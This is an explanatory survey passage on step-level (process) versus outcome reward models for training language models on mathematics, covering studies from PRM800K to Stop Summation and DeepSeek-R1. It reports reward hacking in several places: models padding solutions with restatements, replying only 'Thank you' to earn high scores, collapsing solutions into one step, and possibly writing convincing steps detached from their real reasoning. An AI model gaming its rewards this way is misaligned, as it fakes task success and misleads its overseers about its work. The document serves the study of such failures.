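The researchers trained two reward models. After each step, the outcome model predicted whether the solution would end in the right answer, which is an estimate of the step's value. The process model learned from 9,856 step labels, which people produced by reading 1,560 solutions and marking the first major mistake in each. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false, or if the model solving the problem would have to undo it to reach the right answer. To apply the second criterion, people had to consider what would follow from the step, as they do when giving approval.

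For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions. Either a majority vote or a reward model then picked one.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Faulty working behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
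| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two methods did about equally well on final answers, but training on answers alone produced faulty working much more often. With a reward model, the kind of supervision made little difference. The small gaps in the last column are unreliable because the raters often disagreed. The 3.4 per cent figure, for example, would be 0 if both raters had to find a mistake and 6.8 if one was enough.

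The outcome reward model did well because it had in effect learned to check the working. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that outcome reward models may not learn to check steps in other domains. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may improve the user's rating.

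The last row of the table also tests one-step learning. At each step, the program generated 96 candidates for the next line, kept the one with the highest process score and continued from there. It then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions. Each step was its own episode and got no credit from later steps, but the results were about as good as with outcome scores. However, the researchers had started the process reward model from the outcome reward model, so it had already learned from final answers.

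### Eight hundred thousand labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. Their models were based on GPT-4, and the problems came from the MATH dataset. The training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Labellers could mark a step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step also made progress towards the solution. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step. An outcome label already shows that a wrong solution contains a mistake, so the step labels added only the location of the first mistake.

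The researchers had each reward model choose the best of many solutions to a problem, then checked whether its choice had the right answer. They did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Its choices were right on 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, well ahead of the outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9 per cent right, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for majority voting.

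The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison between them is unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. This supports their explanation that the 2022 study found no clear difference in final answers because a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, while step labels do better when there are many of both.

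Lightman and colleagues graded solutions only by their final answers, whereas the earlier study also tested for faulty working. They showed that step labels produce a better judge, but not what happens when a model trains against that judge. Their suggestion that process supervision is both safer and more effective is therefore well supported for choosing among solutions to mathematics problems, but less so for training.

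### Labels without labellers

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with repeated attempts to finish the solution. A second language model, the completer, starts from a given step and writes eight endings. A program compares each final answer with the known one. The step can then get either of two labels:

soft label = (number of endings with the right answer) / 8

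hard label = 1 if at least one ending has the right answer, and 0 otherwise

If three of the eight endings are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The hard label can mark a wrong step as correct. If the completer has a 5 per cent chance of recovering from a wrong step on each attempt, the chance that at least one of the eight endings is right is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent.

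Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained reward models on the hard labels. Reinforcement learning with these step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent using an outcome reward model. *OmegaPRM*, a method from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), produced 1.5 million step labels, using binary search to find the first error in each solution. In a 16-step solution, the program first tests the middle step. If the completer can still reach the answer from there, the error probably comes later; otherwise, it has probably already happened. Repeating this on the remaining half each time takes about four tests instead of 16.

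These labels are assigned to each step, as in process supervision, but they measure outcomes. The soft label estimates the step's value when the completer does the rest, and nobody judges whether the reasoning is acceptable. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes step labels that measure local correctness from those that measure expected contribution to the answer.

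In mathematics this substitution is fairly safe, because a program can check the answer and there are few ways to cheat. In a task with a flawed outcome measure, a step that prepares a successful hack would get a high label. The same problem arose in the MONA loan experiment, where hacking returned when a frozen model's results served as approval. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in mathematics the labels are often worse than people's, and describes a filter that keeps labels only where different sources agree.

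### Progress under a second model

A label that estimates the chance of success mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position before it. Suppose one step lowers a solution's chance of success from 60 to 55 per cent, while another raises a different solution's chance from 30 to 50 per cent. The first step gets the higher label, although only the second improved its solution's chances.

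Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed scoring the change instead. The progress made by a step is

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s),

the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. In the example, the two lines score −0.05 and +0.20. This is an advantage, but under a policy μ, called the prover, that differs from the policy π in training. During reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is

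Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a),

where α sets the weight of progress. The first term is the ordinary outcome signal. The second credits a step only with its own progress, as in one-step learning. If the learner added up all later progress too, each chance "after" one step would cancel the chance "before" the next. Only the final result minus the current chance would remain, which would teach the learner nothing that the outcome did not.

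The prover has to be a different policy for a similar reason. The usual algorithm already estimates the learner's own advantages from outcomes, so adding them again gives no new information. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can solve the problem from almost anywhere. For example, suppose the learner has a 10 per cent chance of success after step A and a 30 per cent chance after step B. A prover could be the same learner with several attempts, which succeeds if any attempt is right:

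| Prover | Success after A | Success after B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Best of 4 attempts | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| Best of 32 attempts | 97% | Nearly 100% | 3 points |

The prover with four attempts distinguishes the steps most clearly, and four attempts also worked best when Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide a search for solutions. They then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Progress scores raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent over outcome rewards alone and made learning five to six times as efficient. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both learners. Earlier automated step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2 per cent.

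This partly answers the question of what future behaviour an overseer should assume when judging an action. At least for these models, the most useful measure of a step was how much it would help a solver of moderate ability. Human raters could judge steps the same way, but this experiment used automated labels and a known answer, so it doesn't show how well they would do it.

### Harmless steps that raise the total

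Setlur and colleagues tried rewarding the strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The model learned to rephrase the question and never solve it, because the prover could still succeed after each rephrasing, which earned a high score. Labels for correctness have the same weakness.

Suppose a reward model scores each step by the probability that it is correct. A correct solution has three steps, scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A wrong solution has the same first two scores but 0.1 for its last step. A line that restates something already known scores 0.95, and so does a reply consisting only of "Thank you".

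| Reply | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Right solution and 3 restatements | 5.15 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Wrong solution and 10 restatements | 11.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| "Thank you" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A learner that maximises the sum of step scores will pad its solutions with restatements, and with enough padding a wrong solution outscores a right one. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 doesn't solve this, because the learner then compares single steps, and a restatement scored 0.95 still beats a difficult step scored 0.6. TAMER's trainers could withhold praise from an agent that kept repeating itself, but someone judging only correctness has no reason to mark down a correct restatement.

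OpenAI's labellers ran into this problem in the first phase of their project. Each solution continued from a randomly chosen step that they had marked positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. Such steps would get progress scores of about 0. *VersaPRM* (2025) addresses the problem by labelling correct steps that help separately from correct steps that are redundant, such as encouragement or repetition.

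### Using the lowest score

Another solution is to change how the learner combines the scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, gave every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score as its return, and gave later steps 0. An extra harmless step then cannot raise the return. They trained a step reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three small Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. These are the average scores of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on five tests:

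| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | About 30 after 80 training steps |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 as reported; the five scores average 48.3 |
| Answer checks only | 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, with answer checks on a tenth of problems | 53.3 |

With summed scores, the run collapsed after 25 training steps. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote three planning steps followed by six solution steps. The planning scored well and some of the solution steps contained mistakes, so training made planning more likely and solving less likely, until the model planned without solving anything.

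With the minimum, training on step scores improved the model about as much as training on answer checks did, and took roughly 30 per cent as many training steps. Adding a few answer checks helped all three models. For the model in the table, nearly all of the gain came from one competition test, where its score rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. The average gain for the other two models was 2 to 3 points.

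Taking the minimum step score delayed gaming but did not prevent it. In every run that relied on step scores alone, the model eventually got high scores without solving the problem. In the run that Cheng and colleagues describe, this happened at training step 270, when the step scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. As the last row of the padding example shows, taking the minimum removes the reward for extra steps but also rewards leaving out the difficult ones. The reward model processes a solution from left to right, so its score for a polite remark does not reflect that nothing follows. Checking the final answer catches this, because these outputs do not contain the right answer.

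The method of scoring steps can create a loophole. When the researchers compared each response with the average score per step, the calculation penalised responses with more steps, and the model learned to write its whole solution as one enormous step. Answer checks also miss some faults. In a further run with the step scores doubled, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker marked them correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

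### Why DeepSeek stopped using step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step reward models and abandoned them while developing a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also found that a learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek relied on checks of the final answer instead.

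The Qwen experiments support this conclusion for step scores used alone, but "inevitably" is too strong when developers combine step scores with other signals. Training on the minimum step score with a few answer checks was stable, and progress scores worked better than outcome rewards. Both experiments were much smaller than DeepSeek's training, though, and longer training gives a model more time to find loopholes.

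According to Liu and colleagues, step reward models often work better than outcome reward models for choosing among solutions, but their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a simple outcome reward can beat them. A reward model used only to choose can be misled only by mistakes already among the candidates, whereas a model trained on its scores learns to produce more of whatever it overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns against using learned step scores as the main reward.

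### The cost of a step label

The two human studies show how much work step labelling involves. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels and discarded about a quarter of them. At a hypothetical half a minute per label, the labelling alone would take about 9,000 hours. Candidate labellers first had to answer 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent. In the 2022 study, the researchers removed about 20 per cent of their data, partly because some annotators disagreed too often with others.

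Automated labelling uses computing time instead of human labour. At eight endings per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 endings before it can be used for training. The method also needs a known answer, so it is easiest to use on problems that least require human judgement. Once a reward model has been trained on either kind of label, it can score as many steps as training requires, although Liu and colleagues point out that running and maintaining it also costs money.

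Human labellers also had help from known answers. OpenAI gave them the correct final answer, and the annotators in the 2022 study saw a complete worked solution. Both studies therefore measure how well people judge steps when they know the correct answer. Someone approving the steps of an open research problem would not have this help, and would probably be slower and make more mistakes.

### AI judges and AI assistance

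An AI system can make human labels more useful by choosing what people label. OpenAI mostly showed its labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the reward model must have missed a mistake in them. In a simulation with the large reward model as labeller, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this kind of selection made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Retraining the selecting model as labels came in was unstable and brought no improvement.

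The experiments on mathematics show that AI can direct people's attention to useful examples, but not that its criticism lets them judge steps they could not otherwise understand. Uesato and colleagues think process supervision needs this kind of help with understanding to compete with outcome supervision in general. For example, a developer can train a system to design computer chips by measuring power consumption and area, but judging each design decision requires an expert in chip layout. The researchers suggest providing this help through Christiano's amplification or debate between AI systems.

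AI systems can also judge steps. Cheng and colleagues tested their reward model on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first error in a solution. Its average F1 score was 57.5, slightly above 56.5, the best the benchmark had previously reported for such models. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a judge finds most errors and raises few false alarms. That result dates from April 2025, and later judges may be considerably better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that the step reward models of the time did poorly on harder problems, and that general language models prompted to criticise each step did better than they did. Liu and colleagues find that a language model's skill as a judge is closely related to its skill at reasoning, so these critics should improve as models do.

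Some newer judges write an explanation before giving a score. Judges can also use written criteria. Yang and colleagues describe a method in which one language model extracts rules and another checks answers against them. A written explanation gives a person something to check, but it can also persuade them to accept a wrong verdict, as the chatbots trained on ratings did.

### Steps outside mathematics

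Step judging had spread to other subjects by late 2026, though *PRO-Step* (2026), published in September, still describes the research as concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. Its own method is for systems that look up documents as they reason, so the judge must check both whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved text supports it. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step judgements to written protocols for biology experiments, with separate labels for each step, the type of any error and the protocol as a whole.

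An agent's actions are harder to judge than lines of algebra. Opening a particular web page while booking a trip, for example, may turn out to be useful or a waste of time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of such an action is not clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from what eventually happens. Automated step labels for agents therefore depend on outcomes, and a series of actions might exploit a flaw in how those outcomes are measured. The paper instead proposes rule-based checks derived from each operation's declared input and output types. A program can run these checks without a learned judge, but they may not catch a correctly formatted booking for the wrong hotel.

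The steps a language model writes may not be the ones its internal computation depended on. A model trained on approval of its written steps could learn to make them convincing while reaching the answer in some other way. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its training graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.
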